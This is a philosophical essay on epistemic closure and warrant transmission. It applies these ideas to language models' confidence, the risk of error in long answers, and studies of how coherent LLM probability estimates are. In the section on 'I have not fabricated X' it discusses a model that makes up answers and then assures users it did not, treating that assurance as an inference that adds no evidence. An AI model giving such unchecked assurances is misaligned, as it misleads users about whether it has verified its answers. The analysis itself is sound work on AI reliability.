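The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* includes several simple counterexamples to simpler versions of the principle. A complicated theorem of logic follows from everything you know, but you don't know the theorem if you have never grasped it. Someone may know that she has ten fingers, and that if she has ten, the number of her fingers isn't prime, but never draw the conclusion. Someone else knows that she starts a new job today. She also believes that she will either start a new job or meet a handsome stranger, but only because her astrologer told her so. None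 of these people believes *Q* because *P* implies it, so these cases aren't counterexamples to Alspector-Kelly's version of the principle.

Closure leaves open how you know *Q*. Transmission adds that you know it *because* you inferred it from *P*, though you may also know it in another way. In Alspector-Kelly's example, a colleague phones to tell you that a department meeting has reached its quorum of ten. You then arrive, count twelve people and infer that there is a quorum. You already knew that from the call, but the inference gives you a second way of knowing it.

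Transmission implies closure, since anyone who knows *Q* because of an inference knows *Q*. But closure doesn't imply transmission. Everyone inside a locked building may have a key because they needed one to get in, not because going in gave them one. Similarly, everyone who knows *P* and infers *Q* might know *Q*, but some of them may have needed to know *Q* before they could know *P*. Closure would then always hold, but transmission would fail in those cases.

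The philosopher Crispin Wright drew attention to such failures in the 1980s. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, warns that "transmission" can stand for at least six ideas, most of which aren't equivalent. Moretti and Piazza give one precise version in *When warrant transmits and when it doesn't*. They use "warrant" to mean justification, so a false belief can have it.

### The toadstool and the twins

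Wright's example of success is about a man called Jones. You learn that three hours ago Jones accidentally ate a large risotto of *Boletus satana*, a poisonous toadstool. You conclude that he has absorbed a lethal dose of its toxins, and from this that he will soon die. According to Moretti and Piazza, evidence *E* for a premise *P* transmits its support to a conclusion *Q* if three conditions hold:

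- *E* warrants *P*, and you know that *P* implies *Q*.
- You gain a warrant for *Q*. It may be your first, or a new one that would have been your first if you hadn't had another, or one that makes your existing warrant stronger.
- The gain depends on both parts of the first condition. If *E* hadn't warranted *P*, or you hadn't known that *P* implies *Q*, you wouldn't have made it.

The toadstool case meets all three. If you knew that the toadstools in this risotto were low in toxins, the meal wouldn't warrant the belief that the dose was lethal, and you would have no reason to expect Jones's death.

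A new warrant for a belief can be worth having even if it doesn't make you more confident. Suppose you wake up on a train to Edinburgh, see a sign for Newcastle, and so know that you aren't in Edinburgh yet. The ticket controller then mentions that the train hasn't reached Scotland, which also implies that you aren't in Edinburgh. If you later read that hooligans have been putting up Newcastle signs in Edinburgh station, the sign no longer supports your belief, but the controller's remark still does.

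The dependence condition excludes cases in which the evidence supports the conclusion without help from the premise. You see Jones kick a ball between two white posts, conclude that he has scored a goal, and infer that a game of soccer is taking place. What you saw supports the claim that a game is taking place whether or not he scored, because it would still indicate a game if you had noticed the assistant referee flag him offside, which would have meant there was no goal.

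In Wright's main example of failure, you know that Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, conclude that she is Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. Her looks can support the belief that she is Jessica only if you have some other reason to rule out Jocelyn, such as knowing that Jocelyn is abroad. That reason would already support your conclusion, so the inference would add no further support. If you have no such reason, you lack a warrant for both the premise and the conclusion. Closure holds in both cases, because you never have a warrant for the premise without having one for the conclusion.

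Whether this inference succeeds depends on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) replaces the girl's looks with her passport, which gives her name as Jessica. The passport can support "she is Jessica" even if we have no prior reason to rule out Jocelyn, so its support passes to "she isn't Jocelyn".

### The zebra and the disguised mule

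In 1970 Fred Dretske used the following case to argue that closure itself fails. You are at the zoo, looking at an animal in the zebra enclosure. It looks like a zebra, and you know that it is one. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule disguised as one. But you haven't washed the animal or tested its DNA, and a well-disguised mule would look the same. Dretske concluded that you know it is a zebra but don't know that it isn't a disguised mule.

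Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, published in 1981, gives the same result. Nozick proposed that you know *P* only if your belief is sensitive, meaning that you wouldn't believe *P* if it were false. Your belief that the animal is a zebra is sensitive, because if it weren't a zebra it would be, say, a rhino, and you wouldn't take it for a zebra. But if it were a disguised mule, you would still believe that it wasn't, so that belief isn't sensitive. Nozick welcomed the failure of closure because it answers a familiar sceptical argument. You can't know that you aren't a bodiless brain in a vat, fed exactly the experiences you are having now, because you would still believe you weren't if you were. The sceptic infers that you don't know you have hands, but this inference fails without closure.

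In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson looks well, and so knows that he is well. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. Nozick therefore refined the condition to require only that, if he were ill, she wouldn't believe he was well *by the same method*, which in her case is looking at him.

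The refinement also helps with a case that looks worse for sensitivity. Suppose a region has many fake barns, none of them red, and a visitor sees a real red barn. If it hadn't been a red barn, the visitor would not have believed "that's a red barn". But if it hadn't been a barn, it would have been a fake of another colour, and the visitor would still have believed "that's a barn". On the simple version of sensitivity, the visitor knows that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn. Defenders reply that the visitor inferred "barn" from "red barn", whereas with a white fake the visitor would have had to infer it from something else, which is a different method.

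Even the refined condition seems too strict. Suppose you leave a glass of lemonade with ice cubes on the patio for four hours in 95°F heat. You know that the ice has melted. But if it hadn't, because someone had put the glass in the fridge, you would still remember leaving it outside and believe that the ice had melted.

### What it costs to deny closure

Critics point out that if Dretske is right, a visitor to the zoo could truthfully say, "I know that it's a zebra, but I don't know that it isn't a disguised mule." Philosophers call such sentences abominable conjunctions. The problem remains even if the visitor doesn't use the word "know". If people should assert only what they know, the visitor may assert that the animal is a zebra but must not assert that it isn't a disguised mule.

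Alspector-Kelly replies that such sentences sound wrong mainly when people say them about themselves. In his example, he and his wife read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While she fetches coffee, he asks the ticket agent whether the timetable has changed and is told that it hasn't. He thinks he can now say that she knows when the train leaves, although she doesn't know that the timetable is still valid. That sounds better than the zebra sentence, but some listeners would credit her with both pieces of knowledge or with neither, so the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who already accepts closure.

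A logical objection is more serious. "It's a zebra" entails "it's either a zebra or not a disguised mule". Since no zebra is a disguised mule, this is logically equivalent to "it isn't a disguised mule". So anyone who thinks that we keep our knowledge both when we add an "or" to a claim and when we move to an equivalent claim has to accept the inference that Dretske rejected. Dretske and Nozick accepted both steps, and Alspector-Kelly concludes that their theories as written are inconsistent. A consistent opponent of closure has to reject at least one of these steps, though both seem beyond doubt.

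Many philosophers prefer safety to sensitivity. Zoos practically never disguise mules, so your belief that the animal isn't a disguised mule is as safe as your belief that it is a zebra, and closure still holds. But the belief about the mule would be safe whatever its basis, even if you held it because an astrologer told you. The inference from "zebra" does nothing to make it safe, which is odd if closure is meant to describe how people extend their knowledge by reasoning. Safety also has trouble with conclusions like "my lottery ticket lost", where the alternative is unlikely but not far-fetched.

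### Keeping closure without transmission

Wright accepts closure but argues that transmission sometimes fails. Evidence often supports a conclusion only given certain background information. A boiling kettle is a sign that its contents are at about 100°C if you know that the liquid is water and that you are near sea level, but not if you are on a high mountain. Sometimes the premise you draw from the evidence implies part of the background information you needed. Wright calls this pattern the information-dependence template, and argues that the evidence's support for the premise then can't pass to that information. The animal's appearance supports "zebra" only if you have reason to rule out disguised mules, so you can't acquire that reason by inferring from "zebra" that it isn't a disguised mule.

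This also explains why closure holds, since whoever has a warrant for the premise must already have one for the conclusion. In the zebra case, the warrant for the conclusion could be background evidence that disguising a mule would be expensive, easy to discover and of no benefit to the zoo. No such evidence seems available against the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat, because a brain in a vat would seem to have all the same evidence, so Wright relies on entitlement in that case.

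The requirement may be too demanding, because you would need a prior warrant against every possibility that could mislead you, including ways of disguising animals that you have never imagined. Stine (1976) avoids this demand by treating the painted mule as irrelevant in normal circumstances. In her view, you therefore know that you are looking at a zebra even if you have no particular evidence that it isn't a painted mule.

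Having a warrant for a conclusion is also not enough for knowing it. Suppose you believe that the animal isn't a disguised mule only because you inferred it from "it's a zebra", and you have never thought about how zoos behave. On Wright's view, the inference can't give you knowledge, and you aren't relying on the warrant that could. So you arguably don't know the conclusion, in which case closure for knowledge fails after all. This leaves only a weaker principle, that you have a warrant for the conclusion whether or not you use it.

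### Keeping both

Jim Pryor rejects the demand for a prior warrant. On his view, dogmatism, if it looks to you as though there is a hand in front of you, you have immediate, prima facie justification for believing that there is. "Immediate" means it doesn't rest on justification for anything else, so you needn't first rule out that you are a brain in a vat. "Prima facie" means further evidence can defeat it. Once you have justification for "here is a hand", nothing seems to stop it from passing to whatever follows from that claim.

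The test case is G. E. Moore's short argument from 1939, "Here is a hand, so there is a material world," which hardly anyone finds satisfying. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) contrasts Wright's own "conservative" diagnosis with Pryor's. For Wright, a visual experience supports "here is a hand" only if you already have some warrant for thinking that there is a material world, so the argument can't supply that warrant. For Pryor, the support does pass to the conclusion, but the argument can't persuade someone who doubts that there is a material world, because they will also distrust the experience. He thinks the argument begs the question against the doubter, and that people mistake this for a lack of justification.

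The dogmatist doesn't have to claim that Moore's argument achieves anything. Moretti, in *The dogmatist, Moore's proof and transmission failure*, argues that if dogmatism is true, the argument doesn't transmit justification to its conclusion. The experience of a hand would directly justify believing in a material world as well as in the hand, much as the kick between the posts directly indicates a soccer game. He thinks dogmatism's reply to the sceptic still works. Not everyone agrees that transmission failure favours Wright. McBride (2017), in *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*, argues that Wright's position has no advantage over dogmatism.

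Williamson's view that your evidence is whatever you know leads to a similar result. If you know that you have hands, your evidence rules out the possibility that you are a handless brain in a vat.

One objection to the view that support passes from "it's a zebra" to "it isn't a disguised mule" is that you can predict the result before you look. If the animal looks like a zebra, you will conclude that it's a zebra and infer that it isn't a disguised mule. If it doesn't look like a zebra, it can't be a mule successfully disguised as one. Either way you will conclude that it isn't a disguised mule, and you would do so even if it were one, so the method can hardly support that conclusion. Alspector-Kelly compares it to asking an informant whether she is sincere, when she will say yes either way. This argument against transmission doesn't assume that you needed a prior warrant for the conclusion,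 so someone who denies closure can also use it.

### Can the inference add a second warrant?

If you needed a warrant for *Q* before you could get one for *P*, then inferring *Q* from *P* can't give you your first warrant for *Q*. Wright's template is supposed to show that the inference can't give you an additional warrant either. Alspector-Kelly observes that nearly everyone assumes this but that it isn't clear why. People can have several warrants for one belief, as the quorum example shows.

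Moretti and Piazza describe a case in which the inference seems to strengthen an existing warrant. A box contains 9 black balls, 7 red ones and 4 white ones. Five of the red balls and one of the white ones are heavy, and none of the black ones are. Knowing this, you draw a ball blindfolded and notice that it is heavy. You conclude that it is red, and therefore that it is black or red.

| | Before you feel its weight | After |
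|---|---|---|
| The ball is red | 7/20 = 0.35 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| The ball is black or red | 16/20 = 0.80 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Suppose a belief is warranted when its probability is above 0.7. Then you had a warrant for "black or red" from the start, and you now have a stronger one. Yet the case seems to meet Wright's condition for failure. If you hadn't had the earlier warrant, that would most likely be because you had drawn from another box in the experiment, where half of the balls are white and only one in six of the heavy ones is red. The ball's weight wouldn't have supported "red" then either.

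Moretti and Piazza consider a reply on Wright's behalf, on which the evidence fundamentally depends on the share of heavy balls that are red, and the prior warrant for "black or red" merely accompanies it. If that is right, Wright's condition survives but needs more careful wording. They find it more natural to add a requirement, and suggest that even a stronger warrant passes to the conclusion only if the evidence makes the conclusion more likely. The ball's weight counts against its being white, so it can strengthen the warrant for "black or red". But looking like Jessica makes it more likely that the girl is Jocelyn, and looking like a zebra makes it more likely that the animal is a disguised mule, so neither resemblance meets the requirement.

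### "The answer is X, so I have not fabricated X"

A model that reassures a user in this way reasons like the visitor to the zoo. Here, a fabrication is a *false* answer that the model has made up but that seems recalled. It is an open question what "seeming recalled" amounts to in a network, but it might be something like Gemma's stored confidence signal. On this definition the inference is valid, because a true answer can't be a fabrication. It would be invalid if "fabrication" also covered made-up answers that happen to be true.

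Suppose a model considers 100 candidate answers (the figures are invented). Sixty are true and seem recalled. Twenty are fabrications, which also seem recalled. The other 20 are false but don't seem recalled, so they aren't fabrications. The probability that a candidate is true is 60/100 = 0.60, and the probability that it isn't a fabrication is 80/100 = 0.80. Now the model considers a candidate that seems recalled. Eighty of the 100 do, and 60 of these are true:

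$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{recalled}) = P(\text{not fabricated} \mid \text{recalled}) = \frac{60}{80} = 0.75$$

So the same evidence has raised the probability that the answer is true from 0.60 to 0.75, and lowered the probability that it isn't a fabrication from 0.80 to 0.75. The evidence ruled out the 20 false answers that don't seem recalled. Because those answers were false but not fabricated, removing them raises the share of answers that are true and lowers the share that aren't fabrications.

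This doesn't depend on the particular figures. Evidence that every fabrication would produce, but that some other answers lack, makes fabrication more likely. And since truth excludes fabrication, "not fabricated" is always at least as probable as "true". Together these give

$$P(\text{not fabricated}) > P(\text{not fabricated} \mid \text{recalled}) \ge P(\text{true} \mid \text{recalled})$$

Whenever the fact that an answer seems recalled makes it probable enough to believe, the claim that it isn't a fabrication was already more probable than that. Suppose a model gives 960 true answers, 20 fabrications and 20 other errors, and all of them seem recalled except the other errors. Learning that an answer seems recalled then raises the probability that it is true from 96% to just under 98%, and lowers the probability that it isn't fabricated from 98% to the same figure. In a more accurate model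 the second probability falls only a tiny amount, but it never rises.

All three positions can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about what the model knows.

*Closure fails.* Suppose a model learned Australia's capital from its training texts. If the capital had been Melbourne, the texts would have said so and the model would have answered "Melbourne", so its answer is sensitive. But if the model had made the answer up, the answer would still have seemed recalled and the model would still have denied making it up, so its denial isn't sensitive. The model can therefore know that Canberra is the capital without knowing that it didn't make this up. It would have to tell the user, "Canberra is the capital, but I don't know that I didn't make that up," and few users would take that as a reason to rely on the answer. This position is also incompatible with defining knowledge as high enough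 probability, because "not fabricated" reaches any threshold that "true" reaches.

*Closure holds, but transmission fails.* The model may well have a warrant for "I haven't fabricated this", but that warrant is the 0.80 probability it had before the inference. The inference relied on that warrant and didn't add to it. Suppose again that a warranted belief needs a probability above 0.7. "Not fabricated" was warranted at 0.80 and still is at 0.75, while "true" became warranted only when the answer seemed recalled. If there had been 40 fabrications and no other errors, "true" would have stayed at 0.60, below the threshold, even after the answer seemed recalled. On this view, a user who wants to know whether a model has made something up should find out how often it does so on questions of that kind, instead of asking it to reason from its answer.

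*Both hold.* Pryor's dogmatism is about perception, so applying it here means extending it to apparent recollection. If the extension works, seeming to recall "Canberra" immediately justifies the model's answer, and the model may infer that it didn't fabricate it. But the justification is only prima facie. Learning that a quarter of one's apparent recollections are fabrications seems to weaken it, so a dogmatist who knows the figures has little reason to trust the inference. Williamson's view allows a stronger conclusion. If the model knows that Canberra is the capital, its evidence rules out that it fabricated "Canberra", though it has no such evidence for the 20 fabrications.

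The objection about predictable results applies whichever of these positions one accepts. If a model reasons this way from every answer that seems recalled, it will deny fabricating any of them, so its denials can't help identify the fabrications. They could help only if they depended on something that differs between fabrications and true answers.

An outside check is one such thing, as the passport was for the twins. Suppose the user looks up the 80 answers in a reference work that confirms 57 of the 60 true ones and one of the 20 fabrications. Of the 58 confirmed answers, 57 are true, so for a confirmed answer the probabilities of "true" and "not fabricated" both rise from 0.75 to 0.98. With this evidence, inferring that the answer isn't a fabrication is as harmless as inferring Jones's death from the lethal dose.

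### "The answer is X, so my answer X is right"

The conclusion of this similar-looking inference must keep all of the premise's support. Given that the model answered "Canberra", the two claims are either both true or both false, so evidence must affect both equally.

| Claim | At first | The answer seems recalled | The reference work also confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
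| "My answer X is right" | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| "I have not fabricated X" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Nothing independent is gained either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an argument that derives a claim from itself as the simplest case of transmission failure, because whatever justifies the premise already justifies the conclusion without the argument. "My answer X is right" comes close to this. It adds only the fact that the model gave this answer. (The risks of several premises can add up, but the risk from this second one is usually negligible.)

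Opponents of closure have little reason to object. Nozick and Dretske both held that knowledge passes between logically equivalent claims, and "Canberra is the capital, and I answered Canberra" is equivalent to "I answered Canberra, and my answer is right". However, the model's answer would most easily have been wrong if the model had answered "Sydney", not if Australia had a different capital. The model would then have called *that* answer right, so its claim to be right seems insensitive. The defence of sensitivity in the barn case helps here too. A model that reasons from "Sydney is the capital" starts from a different premise, so it arguably isn't using the same method. The defence doesn't work for "I have not fabricated X", because a model that has fabricated an answer reasons from the same premise as one that has recalled it.

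Of the two additions, "I didn't make that up" is therefore riskier for a user, because it sounds as if the model has checked, when it has only inferred this from its own answer.

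## How confident may a model be in a conclusion drawn from many claims?

When a model infers "my answer is right" from its answer, the conclusion is exactly as likely to be true as the answer. Conclusions that rest on many claims are riskier. A model calculating a drug dose may rely on the patient's weight, their kidney function, their other medicines and a dosing table, and a mistake in any of these can make the dose wrong.

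The principle for such cases is multi-premise closure. In Alspector-Kelly's version, you know a conclusion if you know each of several premises and believe the conclusion because together they imply it. But a conclusion that follows only from several premises together can be less probable than every one of them. Closure for a single premise sounds equally obvious but differs here, because a conclusion that follows from one premise is at least as probable as that premise.

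### How risk adds up in a long answer

Suppose a model writes an answer of 20 sentences, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so nearly two in three such answers would contain at least one false sentence.

Errors within one text are seldom independent. In general, for *n* sentences with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

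$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1-\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

For the 20 sentences, this gives a chance between 0 and 0.95 that all of them are correct. The chance is 0.95 if mistakes always occur together, as when a model confuses two people with the same name in 5% of its biographies, gets every sentence wrong in those, and makes no other mistakes. It is 0 if each sentence is wrong in a different 5% of answers, because every answer then contains a mistake. In all these cases, there is one mistake per answer on average.

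A real answer probably lies in between. Suppose the model has the wrong person 4% of the time, and otherwise has a 99% chance of getting each sentence right, independently of the others. Each sentence is then true about 95% of the time, as before, but all 20 sentences are true 0.96 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 79% of the time.

So even if a model states 95% confidence in every sentence and is perfectly calibrated, the reader can't tell whether the whole answer is right 36% or 79% of the time. A reader who needs only one date from a biography can rely on the 95%, but one who adds up 20 cost estimates needs all of them to be right, unless the errors cancel out. To guarantee that a 20-sentence answer is at least 95% likely to be entirely right, however the errors are related, each sentence would have to be 99.75% likely to be right.

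### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes. Both attitudes seem reasonable, though they can't both be right. Alspector-Kelly gives a version about knowledge, in which you know each of the thousands of claims in your book. By multi-premise closure, the principle that you can know what you deduce from several things you know, you can know that they are all true. Yet you admit that at least one of them is probably wrong. A chatbot is in a similar position when a page of unqualified statements ends with a warning that it can make mistakes.

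Lottery tickets raise the same problem, since each ticket very probably lost, but one can reply that nobody knows that a particular ticket lost. That reply is less attractive for a book whose claims are all well researched and could not easily have been false.

One response is to accept closure for single premises but reject it for several. This fits the view that knowledge requires a probability above some threshold. But "I know that Canberra is the capital, and I know that it has a university, but I don't know both" sounds as bad as anything that people who reject single-premise closure must say. Some of the most basic rules of logic also need two premises. It would be strange to know that the train is late, know that you will miss the ferry if it is, and see what follows, yet not know that you will miss the ferry.

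The alternative is to keep multi-premise closure and accept that one can know something improbable. Alspector-Kelly points to Timothy Williamson and Martin Smith as defenders of this view. The view is easiest to understand if knowledge requires safety, meaning that what you know couldn't easily have been false. If no sentence in the book could easily have been false, neither could the whole book, however long it is. On Williamson's theory, your evidence is whatever you know, so if you know every claim in the book, the whole book has a probability of 1 on your evidence. The low probability comes from narrower evidence, such as your past error rate. Your modest preface may still be reasonable, since you may be unable to know that you know all of the claims.

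Smith replaces probability with normality. On his view, evidence justifies a belief if, given that evidence, the belief's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. A lottery win needs no special explanation, so the odds alone don't justify believing that a ticket lost. An error in a carefully researched book does need an explanation, such as a misread source. The book as a whole is false only if some sentence in it is, so its falsehood would need an explanation too. Smith concludes that the author may believe that everything in the book is true, and isn't justified in believing that it contains a mistake. That is hard to accept if the author's last ten books all contained mistakes.

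On Smith's account, a language model's mistake about Australia's capital would need explaining if the model had trained on thousands of texts that name the city. A wrong birthday for an obscure person wouldn't, because models often guess such details. A long answer that includes a few such guesses isn't justified as a whole, even if most of its sentences are.

This dispute affects whether a model could truthfully add "I know all of this" to a long answer, but not what confidence it should state as a forecast. If the errors are independent, the model should give a 36% chance that all 20 sentences are true, whether or not it counts as knowing that they are.

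### Risk in the reasoning

Giving up only multi-premise closure may not be enough. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Joshua Schechter argue that risk also accumulates along a chain of single-premise steps, because each step may be faulty. Suppose someone starts from a mathematical truth beyond doubt and draws 1,000 conclusions, each from the one before, with a 0.1% chance of a slip at every step. The chance of making no slips is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Even if every step happens to be right, this person doesn't seem to know the last conclusion, but they would if single-premise closure held at every step.

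The probability that a chain of reasoning ends in a truth falls as the chain gets longer, even though a mathematical truth itself always has probability 1. A model that writes out a long calculation may therefore be justified in being sure of each line but not of the result.

A defender of single-premise closure can reply that the principle covers only someone who believes a conclusion *because it follows*, so it doesn't apply when a slip leads to a conclusion that doesn't follow. If every step was valid, each one preserved knowledge, and the person knows the last line, though they don't know that they made no slip. Das and Salow similarly defend claims to know by counting only inferences from knowledge.

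The reply has the awkward implication that someone can know a theorem they would be unwise to bet on, given how often they slip. Anyone who accepts that has little reason to deny that an author can know a whole book to be true. The reply also doesn't help a reader, who can't tell a chain with a hidden slip from one without. Checking the steps with a separate program does help. If that reduced the risk of a slip to one in a million per step, a chain of 1,000 steps would be entirely sound 99.9% of the time.

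### Do stated confidences obey the laws of probability?

These calculations treat a model's stated confidences as probabilities, which makes sense only if they follow the rules of probability. If one claim entails another, the model should be at least as confident in the second as in the first. Its confidences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Confidences that satisfy all such rules are called coherent, and researchers can test for coherence without knowing which claims are true.

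In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) used GPT-4o to write 517 claims of uncertain truth, such as that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. GPT-4o also wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim, and the researchers checked all the statements by hand. Seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each statement was true, as a percentage averaged over five attempts.

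On average, the models gave the more specific claim a lower confidence in 58% of pairs, and the more general claim a higher one in 72%. For GPT-4o the figures were 66% and 74%. Random confidences would pass about half the time. However, Freedman and Toni counted equal confidences as failures, reasoning that there was always a real possibility that the general claim was true and the specific one false. A model that tends to give round numbers will often fail by giving both claims the same confidence, even if it never rates a conclusion below its premise.

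The negation test doesn't have this problem, and the models did badly on it. A model's confidence in a claim and its confidence in the claim's negation should add up to 100%. The models' totals were off by more than 5 points for 86% of the claims, and by more than 15 points for 64%. GPT-4o's totals were off by more than 15 points for 46%. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

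Newer models can do much better. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) cite a study in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. Their own experiment used 160 items with three possible labels each, such as whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another. They asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, whether each label applied and whether it did *not* apply. The sum of its two stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.12 on average. With the token probabilities of "yes" and "no", the average difference was 0.29, mostly in the opposite direction. The token probabilities favoured "no" on both questions in 196 of the 480 pairs, while the stated probabilities favoured "no" on both in only 10 and "yes" on both in 47. Some of the incoherence therefore depends on how one measures the model's confidence.

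Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. On the negation pairs, its probabilities missed a sum of 1 by only 0.06. But when they asked about the three labels separately, its probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. It was about 5 percentage points too confident in each label, which added up to the extra 0.14 across all three.

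Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models follow the rule for how risk accumulates. To answer "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?", a model has to identify the director and then his birthplace. Its confidence in the whole answer should equal its confidence in the first step times its confidence in the second, given that the first is right. Its confidence in the whole answer should also be no higher than when it is asked directly where David Fincher was born.

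Stated confidence seemed to pass for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, but it was nearly always close to 1, and the product of numbers close to 1 is also close to 1. It differed from the product by only 0.06 on average, and was higher for the full question than for the easier one in 4.9% of cases. The model also stated confidence close to 1 in answers that excluded one another. When the researchers sampled 16 answers to a question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer, the sum differed from 1 by about 5 on average.

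They also measured confidence by how many of the 16 answers agreed. By that measure, the model's confidence differed from the product by 0.26 and was higher for the harder question 31% of the time. Some of those violations may be noise, since each confidence estimate comes from so few answers.

Incoherence can also be measured in money. A forecaster whose probabilities don't fit together is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets on which the forecaster loses money whatever happens. In an example from *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a share price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. Someone could sell the model the combined bet for 0.8167, buy the two separate bets from it for 0.7833, and keep the difference whatever the share price did.

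They put such questions to 15 models, asking each question in a separate session. The profit they could guarantee by betting against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar wagered for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when they added questions about two shares at once, where confidence in a joint claim has to reflect the risk in its parts. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

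These results also bear on whether a model that says "I am 90% sure" can be literally reporting a credence. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, cite Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that the conditions for attributing beliefs to a model include coherence, accuracy, uniformity and use. Stated confidences are often incoherent, but Matta and colleagues point out that the fault may lie in the measurement rather than in the model's beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer beliefs from how well they predict a model's outputs, and find it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs.

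### Does confidence follow the evidence?

Confidence in a claim should rise with evidence for it, fall with evidence against it, and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether models' confidence behaves this way by adding different kinds of text to questions. The table shows GPT-4o's average stated confidence and accuracy on 200 science questions and 200 school mathematics problems.

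| Text added to the question | Science: confidence | Accuracy | Mathematics: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 92.4% | 24.0% |
| True evidence | 98.6% | 91.5% | 99.1% | 97.0% |
| Evidence for another question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 89.0% | 19.5% |
| Conflicting (false) evidence | 87.5% | 67.5% | 88.3% | 16.5% |
| True evidence plus some false sentences | 97.7% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |

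True evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered it, and on the science questions lowered it slightly more than false evidence did. In mathematics, true evidence raised accuracy by 73 points but confidence by only 7, because the model had been almost certain from the start.

The older GPT-3.5 did worse. False worked solutions to mathematics problems raised its confidence from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It may have treated the false solutions as correct. If so, its rising confidence was consistent, because it applied to whatever answer the model gave, not to one fixed claim. For the same reason, the experiment is only a rough test of the rule about contrary evidence.

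The models were also more confident when the evidence came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post, though their answers weren't always more accurate. Both models are now old, but *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) found that eight newer reasoning models still differed from people in how likely they judged a conclusion to be. This difference doesn't show whose judgements were better.

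### Coherence and calibration

A model's confidences are coherent if they are consistent with one another, and calibrated if they match the facts. As an extreme example of coherence without calibration, Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. If this forecaster is also certain that no price will fall, the two confidences are consistent, but both are badly wrong.

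A model can also be calibrated without being coherent. In an invented example, a model rates 200 claims and their 200 negations. It states 80% confidence in 100 of the claims and 40% in their negations. Eighty of these claims are true, so 20 of their negations are true. For the other 100 claims, it states 40% confidence in both the claim and its negation, and half of these claims are true. Of the 100 statements rated 80%, 80 are true. Of the 300 rated 40%, 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 are true, which is 40%. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidences in a claim and its negation sum to 120% in the first group and 80% in the second, when coherence requires 100%.

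In practice, coherence and calibration seem to be loosely related. Andrews and Sarkar found that more coherent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across 15 models. But according to Matta and colleagues, common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of probability rules unchanged.

Coherence, or consistency with the rules of probability, doesn't determine how confident a model should be in a long answer. If the model states 95% confidence in each of 20 sentences, any figure from 0 to 95% for the whole answer is coherent. To find out whether 95% is too high for the whole answer, someone has to grade complete answers and count how many contain no mistakes.

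## What entitles a model or its user to rely on its answers?

Someone who grades a model's answers relies on an answer key, their eyesight, and their memory. They could check each of these, but every check would rely on something else they hadn't checked. If people had to prove a source reliable before relying on it, they could never start. Entitlement, a right to rely on something without first having evidence for it, would avoid this problem. The philosophers Crispin Wright and Tyler Burge have both developed the idea, but Graham and Pedersen (2020), in *Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement*, warn that the two are not pursuing the same project.

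### Trusting what an inquiry takes for granted

In his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), Wright thinks that entitlement is a kind of warrant that doesn't require evidence. He starts from an argument for scepticism. You can't get evidence that you aren't dreaming, because collecting it might be part of the dream. The sceptic concludes that you have no warrant for thinking you are awake, and so none for anything you seem to see. Wright grants that you can't get the evidence, but the sceptic's conclusion follows only if evidence is the sole kind of warrant.

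Suppose you count the books on a shelf and get 26. Your result presupposes that you counted correctly, that your memory was working and that no books popped in or out of existence while you weren't looking. According to Wright, you are entitled to trust a presupposition of this sort if it meets two conditions:

- You have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

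You could have your eyes tested, for example, but you would then need your eyes to read the optician's report.

The second condition keeps people from claiming an entitlement to trust whatever they like. Wright imagines someone who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice. The project presupposes that the method works, but this person isn't entitled to trust it, because they could compare the predictions with the results, and that check would be more secure than the dice.

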